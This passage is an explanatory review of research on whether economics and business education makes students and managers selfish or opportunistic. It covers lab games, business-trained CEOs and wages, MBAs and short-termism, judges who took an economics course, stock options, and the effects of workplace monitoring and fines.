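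The lesson may have worked partly as a reminder. *Large Effects of Small Cues* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments in which Israeli and American students solved a word-search puzzle, then imagined running a company with falling profits and decided how many workers to lay off. Students who had searched for words like "inflation" and "monopoly" laid off more workers than those who had searched for neutral words, and students who had searched for words like "solidarity" laid off fewer. This was true of both economics students and others, although the puzzles didn't teach them a theory of human nature. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the smaller effects in later versions of the Wall Street Game are a reason not to expect too much from such cues.

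A short lesson can influence behaviour outside the laboratory. Frey and Meier cite a Canadian experiment in which André Blais and Robert Young gave students a 10- to 12-minute introduction to a rational-choice model of voting during a national election campaign. The lesson lowered their turnout by 7 percentage points. A single vote is in fact very unlikely to decide an election, as such models assume, so these students may have learned a fact rather than become selfish, though other voters lose their participation either way.

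### A semester, or a whole degree

In a study published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles tested whether ordinary courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst have lasting effects of this kind. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi 2024) reports that 207 of the 295 students in four intermediate microeconomics courses and one nutrition course took part. At the start and end of the semester, they played dictator and trust games for money, and also earned money for correctly guessing what others would do.

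Over the semester, the economics and nutrition students changed by similar amounts. *Does economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2021, working-paper version) reports no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest. The one possible effect was on a question about immigration, where economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive policy by 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.59).

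The immigration result also suggests how large an effect the other results rule out. In their 2019 slides, also titled *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, Girardi and colleagues report a standard error of 0.13 standard deviations on that question, with 156 economics students and 46 others. If the estimates from the games were about as precise, one near zero would rule out effects larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ifcher and Zarghamee's lesson lowered gifts in the dictator game by about 0.31 standard deviations. Girardi and colleagues could therefore probably have detected an effect that large at the end of a semester, but could easily have missed one half the size.

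Students normally take an introductory course before intermediate microeconomics. Any harm from that course would already have been present at the start of the semester, so it would have looked like selection.

Chinese university admissions make it possible to test the effect of a whole degree. Students list the subjects they want, and a cutoff score in the entrance exam decides who gets into each. Students just above and just below the cutoff for economics are much alike, so which of them study it is close to random. *Three Essays on Development in China* (Lin, 2022) compares such students in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, in a chapter written with Binkai Chen and Ao Wang. Those who got into economics or business showed no significant change in how much they cared about others, but were more inclined to believe that other people are selfish. The comparison covers everything that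 comes with the degree, including several years among economics classmates, so lectures may not be the only reason for this belief.

In Granada, Espín and colleagues also found a change in beliefs without a change in social preferences. They compared the first-year students in their survey with the older ones. Concern for people with less money was lower among economics and business students from the first year, and their gap with other students was practically the same in later years. But with only about 60 economics and business students in their first year, the survey could have missed a widening of 15 points or more. Agreement that higher unemployment benefits make people less willing to work changed a good deal:

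| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students | 78% | 87% |
| Other students | 74% | 65% |

The difference-in-differences is about 18 points, and half of it is because other students became less likely to agree with the statement. The statement is also close to what the university's economics courses teach about unemployment, so some students may have been repeating a textbook answer.

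These results fit the earlier example of 100 players, in which people who still care about each other stop cooperating because a lecturer has lowered their expectations. But Girardi and colleagues measured expectations more directly, by paying students for accurate guesses, and found no discernible change. Espín and colleagues think that study had too few students to detect one. A full degree may also change expectations even if a single course does not.

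The clearest sign that teaching changes how much students care about others comes from Berlin, where Petersen and colleagues compared first-term and final-term students in their six dictator-type games. In the ordinary dictator game, final-term business students gave less than first-term ones by 7 percent of the pot, compared with 2 percent in social work. Across all six games, the change in business students relative to social work students (the difference-in-differences) averages about 7.5 percent of the pot. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and teaching contribute about equally to the selfishness of final-term business students.

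Their figures are less certain than they look. They put the standard error of the initial gap in the dictator game at 0.6 percent of the pot, although the gap was measured on only 60 business students and 47 social work students. Gifts in such games vary so much from person to person that about 4 percent would be more realistic. The margin of error on the 7.5 percent estimate is then probably at least 8 percent in each direction, so the range includes zero. The final-term students were also different people from the first-term students, so some generous students may have dropped out before the final term. Petersen and colleagues point out that the two cohorts of business students scored similarly on broad measures of values, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

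### Does it matter what the course contains?

If the self-interest model makes students selfish, courses with less of it should do less harm. Ifcher and Zarghamee's experiment supports this, at least over an hour. A third group, of 89 students, read a lesson with the same title as the self-interest lesson, but about how people *actually* play such games. It included a Canadian experiment in which proposers offered about 45 percent of their money. This group's gifts in the dictator game rose by 25 cents, while gifts by students who had read the self-interest lesson fell by $1.78, so game theory as such was apparently not the problem. The difference of $2.03 has an interval from about $1.00 to $3.10.

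Studies of ordinary courses give less support to the idea that teaching causes the difference. The two instructors' classes at Cornell differed in the expected way, but the doubts about that survey apply to this comparison too. At George Washington University, one of the economics instructors deliberately emphasised the advantages of cooperation, and Yezer and colleagues found no significant difference between that instructor's class and the other. Girardi and colleagues compared conventional microeconomics with a "post-Walrasian" course, named after Léon Walras, whose model of markets leaves out problems such as hidden information and incomplete contracts. They found no discernible effect of either kind of course, although dividing the economics students into smaller groups made each estimate less precise.

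In Zurich, students who specialised in economics learned more economic theory than those who specialised in business. If learning the theory made students less generous, the economics students' generosity should have fallen more. Frey and Meier's fixed-effects estimate of the effect of entering the main part of an economics degree is, if anything, positive. For a student with a 68 percent chance of giving, the estimate rules out a fall of more than about 4 percentage points.

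Courses may also contain material that works against the self-interest model. Yezer and colleagues found that most of their students arrived believing that every deal has a winner and a loser, and had to learn that both sides can gain. Someone who learns this has a reason to cooperate more. Girardi suggests that students may also notice how much markets depend on honesty, since strangers routinely trade without stealing each other's goods.

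Few students in these studies were learning agency theory. Introductory microeconomics is mostly about prices, consumers and competing firms, and a student can pass it without hearing that managers waste shareholders' money. The business students in Zurich and Berlin are the most likely to have met the theory, but nobody measured whether they had. Ghoshal also worried about future managers, who might design harsher pay schemes and controls without becoming less generous in a dictator game.

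Some evidence suggests that a course can influence professionals at work. Snir and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elliott Ash and co-authors, which found that American judges who had taken an economics course ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher sentences than other judges. The change was in how they treated other people rather than in how much money they kept for themselves. To test Ghoshal's charge directly, researchers would randomly assign business students to courses with or without agency theory and then observe how they treat the people who work for them.

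## Do managers with business training run firms differently?

Managers with business training do run firms differently, most clearly in what they pay their workers. No experiment has tested Ghoshal's charge directly, so the evidence comes from comparing people who hold similar jobs but had different training. A manager who enriches himself by misleading others is an opportunist, as the charge predicts. But a manager may also hold down wages because he learned that his duty is to shareholders, or change his decisions because he learned a useful technique. Most of the differences researchers have found at work look like loyalty to shareholders, and only a few look like opportunism.

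### Cheating in business school

Critics of business schools often cite *Academic Dishonesty in Graduate Business Programs*, a 2006 survey by Donald McCabe, Kenneth Butterfield and Linda Treviño. They asked more than 5,000 graduate students at 32 American and Canadian universities whether they had cheated in the past year. Of the business students, 56 percent admitted they had, compared with 47 percent of other students.

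Yezer and colleagues' point that surveys measure candour as well as honesty applies here too. If 60 percent of each group had cheated, and 93 percent of the cheats in business school admitted it but only 78 percent of those elsewhere did, the survey would produce these figures. A nine-point difference in answers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in conduct.

Even if the gap is real, the self-interest model may explain little of it. Engineering students were close behind at 54 percent, and they presumably hear little about agency theory. McCabe and his co-authors found that students who thought their classmates cheated were more likely to admit cheating. This fits the idea that low expectations of others make people behave worse, but cheaters also have a motive to believe that everyone cheats. Because students took the survey only once, it can't separate a teaching effect from a selection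 effect.

### Wages after a business graduate takes over

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) provide much better evidence in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*. They used government employment records to follow 1,300 listed American companies and 2,366 Danish firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree, not necessarily an MBA, for the first time. Using difference-in-differences, they compared these firms with ones that never had a business-trained chief executive, allowing for industry, region and size.

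| Change after the switch | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per worker, after five years | −6.2% | −2.6% |
| Earnings of workers who stayed, after five years | −8.4% | −2.7% |
| Workers' share of the value the firm adds, after five years | −5 points | −3.4 points |
| Profit as a share of assets | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Sales, employment and investment | No clear change | No clear change |

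These changes are relative to the other firms. The new managers gave smaller raises but did not usually cut pay in dollars or kroner. The American estimate of 6.2 percent has an interval from about 1 to 11 percent. The fall in the American labour share is less certain, because Acemoglu and colleagues could not rule out that it continued an earlier decline.

The firms did not grow faster or produce more per worker under their new managers, so the higher profits seem to have come out of wages. Shareholders received most of the benefit. In the American companies, dividends and share buybacks rose by 1.6 percent of assets, and share prices rose too.

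Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at whether managers share windfalls with workers. If German demand for pumps rises, for example, a Danish firm that sells pumps there makes more money through no merit of its manager or workers. When such gains raised value added per worker by 10 percent, hourly wages rose by about 1.7 percent under managers without business degrees but did not rise under business-trained managers. When export demand fell, neither group cut wages.

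They also estimate that the spread of business-trained managers explains about 20 percent of the slowdown in American wage growth since 1980, which seems too high. To get this figure, they divide the 8.4 percent gap by five years and assume that wages go on falling behind by 1.7 percent every year. After 20 years, a worker at such a firm would earn 29 percent less than a similar worker elsewhere, which is beyond anything in the data. If the gap instead stops at 8.4 percent, average wages would be about 1.7 percent lower in total, because the share of employees who work under business-trained managers rose by about 20 percentage points. The slowdown cost workers roughly that much each year for decades, so these managers would explain only about 4 percent of it. The gap was still widening after five years, however, so the true figure may lie in between.

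### Was it the degree?

A company might appoint a business graduate because it already plans to hold down wages. To check this, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at firms whose previous chief executive had retired (or, in Denmark, died), since these firms had not chosen the moment. They found similar effects, with earnings 5.2 percent lower in the United States and 3 percent lower in Denmark. They also looked at American companies with more business graduates among their outside directors, which are more likely to pick a business graduate when the chief executive retires. Wages at these companies moved in the same way as at others before the retirement, but fell behind afterwards.

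A change of leader alone did not explain the effect either, because wages did not fall when one manager without a business degree replaced another. In Denmark, where the records show what people studied, managers with economics degrees had no similar effect on wages. This is hard to explain if the self-interest model is the cause, because economics students encounter it at least as often as business students do. It is easier to explain if the cause is something that business schools teach and economics departments mostly do not, such as a manager's duty to shareholders or methods of cutting costs.

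The timing also supports this. Danish managers who got their business degrees after 1980, when the doctrine of shareholder value was spreading, lowered earnings per worker by 3.6 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for those with older degrees. When a business graduate took over an American company, its annual report started using more words related to shareholder value and cost-cutting.

Appointing a business graduate therefore probably lowers wages, but the training may not be the reason, since people who find it easy to refuse a raise may choose to study business. In the 2022 version of *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu and colleagues tested this with Danish students who chose business because of the influence of role models, which is closer to chance than an ordinary choice of subject. The results suggested that the education itself mattered. The 2025 version omits the test and leaves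 the question for a separate paper. For now, a teaching effect is plausible but less well supported than the effect of appointing a business graduate.

### Loyalty or opportunism?

Ghoshal charged that managers come to resemble the selfish agent of the theory. In one respect these managers resemble that agent less, even if someone who objects to lower wages may feel that Ghoshal has been proved right. Jensen and Meckling's founder spent the firm's money partly to win the "love" and "respect" of his employees. A manager who shares a windfall with the workers may be doing the same thing at the shareholders' expense. From the shareholders' point of view, a business graduate who refuses to share it is the better agent.

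Business-trained chief executives don't keep much of the money for themselves either. After allowing for differences between managers and firms, they earn 2.5 percent more than other chief executives in the United States and 9.7 percent more in Denmark. They may also expect the board to reward them later, but shareholders gain far more.

Holding down wages could still be opportunistic if it broke an unwritten promise to employees. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that hostile takeovers can make money this way. Suppose workers at the pump factory have accepted modest pay in bad years because the old manager always shared the profits of good ones. A new manager who keeps the next windfall for shareholders violates no contract, but he violates the spirit of the arrangement, which counts as opportunism under Williamson's definition. Wage records can't show whether the workers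 had such an understanding. More workers, especially the better paid, did leave after a business graduate took over, but they could have left because they could earn more elsewhere.

### What MBAs learned about buying companies

If business schools shape managers' decisions, those decisions should change when the teaching changes. Jung and Shin (2019), in *Learning Not to Diversify*, tested this with acquisitions in unrelated industries. Business schools once approved of this kind of diversification. From the early 1970s through the 1980s, their teachers came to see it as bad for shareholders, according to OERLive's *Corporate Strategy May Depend on When the CEO Earned Their MBA*.

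Suppose a steel company pays $1.3 billion for a food company whose shares are worth $1 billion. The steel company's shareholders could have bought food shares at the market price, so unless the merger saves money, they have lost $300 million. The chief executive may still like the deal, because running a bigger company usually pays better, and the profits from food may save his job if the price of steel collapses. Agency theorists see this as a typical way for a manager to use shareholders' money for his own purposes.

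Jung and Shin examined about three decades of decisions by chief executives. Chief executives who had earned MBAs under the newer teaching made fewer diversifying acquisitions than those who had earned them earlier. Comparing MBAs with other MBAs partly removes the worry that unusual people choose to take the degree, but it doesn't remove the effects of age. Someone who graduated in 1960 was near retirement by 1990 and had spent much of his career when diversified companies were fashionable. The comparison is therefore most informative when it includes chief executives of the same age without MBAs as a baseline.

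If the teaching did cause the change, it made managers less like the agents in Jensen and Meckling's theory, because they gave up acquisitions that would have served their own interests. Students apparently took agency theory as advice about what a good manager should avoid. But by the time these graduates ran companies, investors punished diversified firms and many executives owned stock options. A manager who thought only of himself might therefore have made the same choice, and neither explanation involves deceiving anyone.

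### MBAs and short-term profits

Studies by Danny Miller and Xiaowei Xu come closest to finding opportunism. In *MBA CEOs, Short-Term Management and Performance* (2019), they report that chief executives with MBAs were more likely than others to inflate reported profits and hold back research spending, and that their companies' market values later suffered. The sample covered about 5,000 chief executives of American companies, according to *MBAs as CEOs*, an article by Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar and well-known critic of MBA courses.

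Managers can inflate profits without breaking the law. For example, a chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit might lower his estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills. Reported profit rises, he collects the bonus, and the losses from unpaid bills appear in a later year. This fits Williamson's definition of opportunism well, since it misleads the shareholders he works for. Cutting research spending is harder to judge, because it may increase his bonus but the research may also have been a waste of money.

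An earlier paper by Miller and Xu, *A Fleeting Glory* (2016), followed 444 chief executives who had appeared on the covers of business magazines. Most companies do worse after such a cover, because magazines pick them at their peak. Companies run by MBAs declined faster, and the difference was still there seven years later. Yet the MBAs' pay rose about 15 percent faster than the others', according to Mintzberg. Rising pay and falling performance look more like self-serving behaviour than anything in the wage records does. But Miller and Xu concluded only that an MBA "either fosters or is related to" such behaviour, so it isn't clear whether the course causes it or the kind of person who takes the course is more prone to it.

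Other findings conflict with theirs. Acemoglu and colleagues saw no change in research spending or in the likelihood of an acquisition after a business graduate took over, and share prices rose at the American firms. The two teams counted different degrees, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same firms before and after the appointment, so they are less likely to have mistaken a difference between companies for a difference between managers. If companies that were already short of ideas tended to hire MBAs, comparing chief executives could make it look as if the MBAs had cut research. *Does CEO Education Matter?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) describes research that used six measures of education and three of performance and found no consistent long-term relationship between them.

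In *CEO long-term orientation and elite university education*, Miller and Xu studied 1,459 American chief executives and found that graduates of top universities spent more on research and reported profits more honestly. This complicates their findings on MBAs, because many chief executives have both an elite education and an MBA. In the American sample that Acemoglu and colleagues used, nearly a third of the business degrees came from Harvard, Wharton and Stanford. So either the effects of a prestigious university and an MBA partly cancel out in the same person, or both degrees are proxies for other traits of the people who hold them.

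### Judges who took an economics course

American federal judges are a useful comparison because they serve for life and earn the same however they rule, so if learning economics changes their rulings, greed is an unlikely reason. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute ran two-week economics courses for federal judges at a beachside hotel. Much of the money came from business and conservative foundations. By 1990, about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

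In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) compared judges' decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For years the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers accepted them in order of application, so the year in which a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course did not simply get different kinds of cases.

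After the course, appeal judges used more economic language and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The result for the agencies is less certain than the result for prison sentences, because in the main analysis judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended, though this trend disappears in some versions of the analysis. Ash and colleagues accept that some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing.

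One possible explanation for the harsher sentences comes from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which a criminal weighs his gain against the penalty multiplied by his chance of being caught. If a fraud brings in $10,000 and the police catch one fraudster in ten, the penalty has to be worse than losing $100,000 to deter him. A judge who thinks this way has a reason to be severe even with a defendant who seems unlikely to offend again, since the sentence is also meant to deter other people. But under the same theory, judges should also count the costs of prison, and the two weeks of lectures were mostly about prices, contracts and regulation, with little about criminal law. It isn't clear how they led to more prison sentences.

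The instructors' opinions may have mattered as much as the theory. Milton Friedman, who often lectured on the course, wanted to legalise drugs. After the course, the chance of prison rose by 8 percentage points for crimes that did not involve drugs and by about 4 for drug crimes, though Ash and colleagues could not distinguish the smaller increase from zero. The estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if judges picked up their teachers' views along with the economics.

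Commentators disagree about whether the judges learned a technique or an ideology. Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences*, whose author attended a similar programme for economics professors at the same centre, treats the course as a source of useful knowledge that improved rulings. Jacobin's *Right-Wing Economics Courses Are Molding the US Judiciary* (2025) takes the opposite view, as its title shows. As evidence for technique, Ash and colleagues cite a finding that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with such training. But the judges used no more statistical language in their opinions after the course than before, so they seem to have learned economic concepts rather than tools for weighing evidence.

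The judges' behavior is relevant to Ghoshal's worry about controls at work, though it isn't opportunism. A judge who relies on deterrence treats defendants much as a manager who relies on controls treats his staff.

### Who chose the stock options?

Agency theory may have influenced companies less through what individual managers learned than through which of its recommendations companies adopted. Frank Dobbin and Jiwook Jung made this argument in *The Misapplication of Mr. Michael Jensen* (2010). Agency theorists had recommended that companies reward executives for a higher share price, appoint independent directors, and have executives own shares so that they would lose money when shareholders did. Dobbin and Jung argue that companies adopted the recommendations that suited executives and large investors, above all stock options, and neglected those that would have restrained executives.

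An executive who holds stock options but no shares has a reason to gamble. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and its chief executive is considering a project that is equally likely to send them to $80 or to $10. The shares would then be worth $45 on average, so shareholders should want him to reject it.

| What the executive holds | If shares go to $80 | If shares go to $10 | Average result |
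|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 shares | Gains $3 million | Loses $4 million | Loses $500,000 |
| 100,000 options to buy at $50 | Gains $3 million | Gains nothing | Gains $1.5 million |

An executive who holds shares would lose money on average, along with everyone else, so he turns the project down. An executive who holds options would gain $1.5 million on average, because he can let them lapse if the price falls. Dobbin and Jung thought that such incentives encouraged the risk-taking that led to the financial crisis of 2008.

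If Dobbin and Jung are right, agency theory did harm by giving executives a respectable argument for stock options, not by making them selfish. Executives who pick the profitable half of a reform and leave out the half that restrains them are already behaving as the theory predicts. Dobbin and Jung's account therefore supports both Ghoshal's complaint about the theory's influence and its pessimistic assumptions about managers.

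Other explanations give the theory a smaller role. Accounting rules favoured options, as did the 1993 tax rule, because until the mid-2000s American companies could usually grant them without deducting a cost from their reported profits. Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy argued in 2003 that boards granted so many because they wrongly thought options were nearly free. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) attributed the level of pay to company size. The market value of large American companies rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did their chief executives' pay, as one would expect if a slightly better manager is worth more to a bigger firm. But Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that companies also grew from the 1940s to the 1970s while executive pay hardly rose, so size can't fully explain pay.

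David Spencer, an economist at Leeds, goes further in an article for the LSE Business Review. He argues that employers had more power than workers long before business schools taught agency theory, and that bad management would have been a problem without it. He thinks economic ideas may support such practices but did not create them. His argument is hard to reconcile with the Danish and American wage records, in which firms in the same economy, under the same laws, paid differently depending on who ran them. It is more persuasive for stock options. Business-trained chief executives in the United States receive only a slightly larger part of their pay in options than other chief executives do, so whatever made options popular affected executives whether or not they had been to business school.

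## Does treating workers as opportunists make them opportunists?

Treating workers as opportunists often makes them less generous with their effort, but there is much less evidence that it makes honest workers cheat. Ghoshal and Moran thought that a distrustful manager's controls make his staff less trustworthy, which gives him a good reason to keep the controls. Researchers have mostly tested one part of this loop at a time, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

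### What a manager learns from watching

The loop starts when a manager decides to watch people because he doesn't trust them. *The Effects of Dependence and Trust on the Decision to Electronically Monitor* describes a simulation in which managers led teams from a distance. Managers who thought their subordinates less reliable chose more intensive electronic monitoring. So did managers who depended more on their subordinates, so distrust is not the only motive. A manager whose bonus depends on one programmer may check her work every day even if he thinks highly of her.

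Monitoring workers may make a supervisor more suspicious of them. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1958 experiment in which the psychologist Lloyd Strickland asked people to supervise two fictitious workers. The workers achieved similar results, but the supervisors monitored one more than the other and ended up trusting that worker less, although that worker had done nothing wrong.

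The supervisors' reasoning was partly sound. Suppose a supervisor believes that 60 percent of workers shirk when nobody is watching, and that shirkers do visibly poor work on half of their unwatched days. If a worker does good work on three unwatched days, the supervisor should lower his estimate of the chance that she is a shirker from 60 percent to about 16 percent. If he watched her on all three days, he learns nothing from her good work. She has had no chance to change his mind, but he has no reason to think worse of her than he did at first, so his estimate should stay at 60 percent.

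Managers may also overrate their own supervision. *Learning Corner With Jeffrey Pfeffer* describes what Pfeffer and the psychologist Robert Cialdini called a "faith in supervision" effect. People tend to think work is better if a supervisor controlled it, even when it is identical to work done with less guidance.

Schweitzer and colleagues' own results were nearly the opposite of Strickland's. In their experiment, pairs of players played the trust game repeatedly for money. In some rounds the first player saw immediately how much the second player returned, and in others only at the end of the experiment. When second players knew in advance which rounds the first player could see, they returned money in those rounds and exploited the first player in the others. The first players did not expect this, took the good behaviour they saw as a sign of good character, and kept passing money in rounds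 they could not watch.

One possible reason for the difference is that Strickland's supervisors could compare a closely watched worker with a less watched one, while Schweitzer and colleagues' players had only one partner. A manager who watches all his staff equally is more like those players, so he may become too trusting instead of too suspicious. But the loop can continue even if his distrust doesn't grow, as long as he keeps watching and never finds out what his staff would do unwatched.

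### How people react to control

When paying, fining or watching people makes them lose goodwill or willingness to work, economists call it crowding out. The psychologists Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson found in 1993 that the effect of surveillance depends on why people think someone is watching. People who believed the observer was checking whether they followed the rules, or judging their performance, later showed less interest in the task for its own sake than people nobody had watched. An observer who was merely curious did not have this effect.

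*The Hidden Costs of Control*, published by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in 2006, reports the best-known economic experiment on the subject. They gave each agent 120 points, let him pass any number of them to a principal, and doubled whatever he passed. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to force him to pass a certain minimum. A purely selfish agent passes as little as he can, so a principal who believes agents are purely selfish should always impose the minimum.

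| Minimum the principal could impose | Average passed by agents left free | Average passed under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Principals earned less when they imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points than when they imposed none, but they earned more with a minimum of 20. Similarly, in the earlier bonus example, a small bonus backfired but a large one worked.

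About seven principals in ten left the agent free when the minimum was 5 or 10. Principals who imposed the minimum expected less from their agents than those who didn't, and many agents took it as a sign of distrust. In another version, the experimenters set a minimum of 10 for everyone, and agents passed considerably more than when a principal chose to impose it. This fits Enzle and Anderson's finding about motives. A bank that makes every teller count the cash twice will probably cause less resentment than a branch manager who demands it of one teller.

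Later experiments have given less support to the idea that control backfires. FORRT's replication database page, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists one repetition of the experiment, by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012), and classes its outcome as mixed. They tested the minimums of 5 and 10 points on 476 people from four student populations. Some agents again gave less when a principal controlled them, but usually not by enough to make control much less effective. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that laboratory results differ between countries on whether the hidden costs exceed the benefits, and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react.

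The results can differ this much because the average combines two opposite reactions. A minimum of 10 makes selfish agents pass 10 points instead of nothing, while some generous agents cut what they pass. If a third of Falk and Kosfeld's agents were selfish, their reaction raised the average by 3.3 points, so the other agents must have lowered it by 8.8 to produce the overall fall of 5.5. In a population with more selfish agents, or with generous ones who take less offence, the two effects could easily cancel out.

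Hardly any of this behaviour is opportunism in Williamson's sense. An agent who passes 10 points when he might have passed 23 has not lied or broken a promise. He has only been less generous to the principal. In terms of the earlier bonus example, his s has fallen, but he has not started to use guile.

Chase Thiel and colleagues came closer to measuring guile in *Stripped of Agency* (2023). They had about 200 American employees do a series of tasks and told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this were more likely to cheat when they later had the opportunity. Thiel and colleagues argue that people who feel controlled feel less responsible for what they do.

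Surveys of employees show little sign that surveillance makes workers much more opportunistic. In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled studies of electronic monitoring and found a correlation of only 0.09 between monitoring and misbehaviour such as theft or deliberate slacking, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between employees. Part of this correlation may arise because firms with a theft problem have more reason to install cameras. Siegel and colleagues also found practically no relationship between monitoring and performance.

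### A fine for late parents

For the loop to work, the damage has to last after the control ends. The best evidence that it can comes from parents, not workers. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents picked up their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level, while it stayed much the same at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

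On one reading, parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, but the fine turned her time into a service they could buy, and they still thought of it that way after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before it was introduced, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and they may have feared that the centre would ask them to take their child elsewhere. The small fine showed them that the consequences were mild. If this explanation is right, there is no reason to think that their consideration for teachers had changed.

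A larger fine might have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they found a similar pattern with payments in an experiment where pairs of Israeli pupils collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs paid a 1 percent commission collected 154, and pairs paid 10 percent collected 219. The larger commission made up for most of the lost goodwill.

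### When monitoring stops real cheating

Some workers cheat when nobody checks on them. The best-known field experiment on this took place at an American company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to charities. Employees were paid more when they reported more pledges, so they could earn more by making pledges up. The company called back a sample of the reported donors to check. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor describe the experiment in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). The company varied how much cheating it reported to the call centres, which looked to employees like a change in how closely it was checking. Headquarters kept calling donors throughout, so it knew how much cheating there really was.

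When employees saw that fewer false reports were being caught, many cheated more. They behaved like what Nagin and colleagues call "rational cheaters", who weigh the gain from cheating against the chance of getting caught. But a substantial share of employees did not react to the change. Williamson assumed a similar mixture when he wrote about a minority from whom honest people need protection.

The experiment also gives the critics some support. Employees who thought the company unfair and uncaring were the most inclined to cheat when checks seemed to become rarer. If the company had caused this dislike, it had also made itself more dependent on checks. But employees who mean to cheat have a motive to tell themselves that their employer deserves it, so the dislike may have been an excuse.

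Nagin and colleagues' results are compatible with Falk and Kosfeld's because the experiments changed different things. Falk and Kosfeld's agents responded to a principal's decision to control or trust them. Employees at the call centres only noticed that fewer cheats were getting caught, and nobody announced that the company had decided to trust them more. The call-centre experiment therefore measured how well checks deter cheating, but not how much offence they cause when a company first introduces them.

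In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied records from 392 American restaurants that had installed software to alert managers to suspicious transactions. For example, a waiter can cancel a bill after the customer has paid in cash, then keep the money. After the software was installed, detected theft fell by about 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent. Most of the change came from existing staff, not from replacing dishonest waiters. If the software had made waiters resentful enough to neglect their customers, sales should have fallen. But the restaurants did not adopt the software at random, so some of the rise in revenue may have had other causes.

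Controls can also do harm in parts of the job that nobody checks. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made students considerably less punctual whatever the penalties were. The students apparently withdrew some goodwill when they were monitored. The researchers found no effect on theft, but only about 10 percent of all the students stole coins, so the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

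How many workers cheat also depends on how the firm pays them. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports another experiment at a call centre for donations, in which over 80 workers made more than 6,500 calls. Paying workers by their performance relative to each other made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. A manager who chose such a scheme because he thought people worked only for their own gain would soon have good reason to monitor his workers. As at the furniture shop with the commissions, this could happen without their character changing.

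### Arce's model

Arce (2007), in *Is Agency Theory Self-Activating?*, also expresses the critics' loop in economists' own terms. In his formal model, agents are rational but may value making their own decisions and dislike being monitored. The manager and the worker start with an efficient relationship. Arce then introduces the agency model and works out how people's preferences change over time. He identifies conditions under which the agency model takes over even though it is inefficient, meaning that it wastes gains the two could have shared, and he calls the model "self-activating" when this happens.

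In models of this kind, a preference usually spreads if the people who have it do better than others. Under close monitoring, a worker who values her independence is miserable, while one who doesn't care about it loses nothing. If workers who don't care about independence become more common, managers lose less by monitoring, so more of them do it. Each manager may be making a sensible choice given the workers he has, but everyone can still end up worse off than before.

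Arce also examines how stable the agency model is when workers who prefer autonomy enter the population. Something similar happens when a real firm hires from outside, and if enough of the new workers prefer autonomy, trust may become worthwhile again.

Arce's model shows that the loop can occur even if people are rational, contrary to one objection. But it does not show that real firms meet the model's conditions. The preference in the model is also for autonomy, which is not the same as honesty, since a worker can hate being supervised and still never steal, whether or not the boss is watching.

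### The loop in numbers

A simpler illustration, which is not Arce's model, shows how much depends on whether watching changes people for good. Suppose a share p of a firm's workers shirk if nobody watches them, and each shirker costs the firm 10 per period. Watching stops the shirking. It costs 3 per worker, and each willing worker who resents it withdraws goodwill worth 2. On average, not watching costs 10p per worker and watching costs 3 + 2(1 − p). Watching pays only if

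10p > 3 + 2(1 − p), so p must exceed 5/12, or about 0.42.

Only 20 percent of the workers would shirk, but the manager learned at business school that 60 percent would. He therefore expects to lose 6 per worker if he doesn't watch them and 3.8 if he does, so he watches them. This actually costs him 4.6 per worker, while trusting everyone would have cost him 2.

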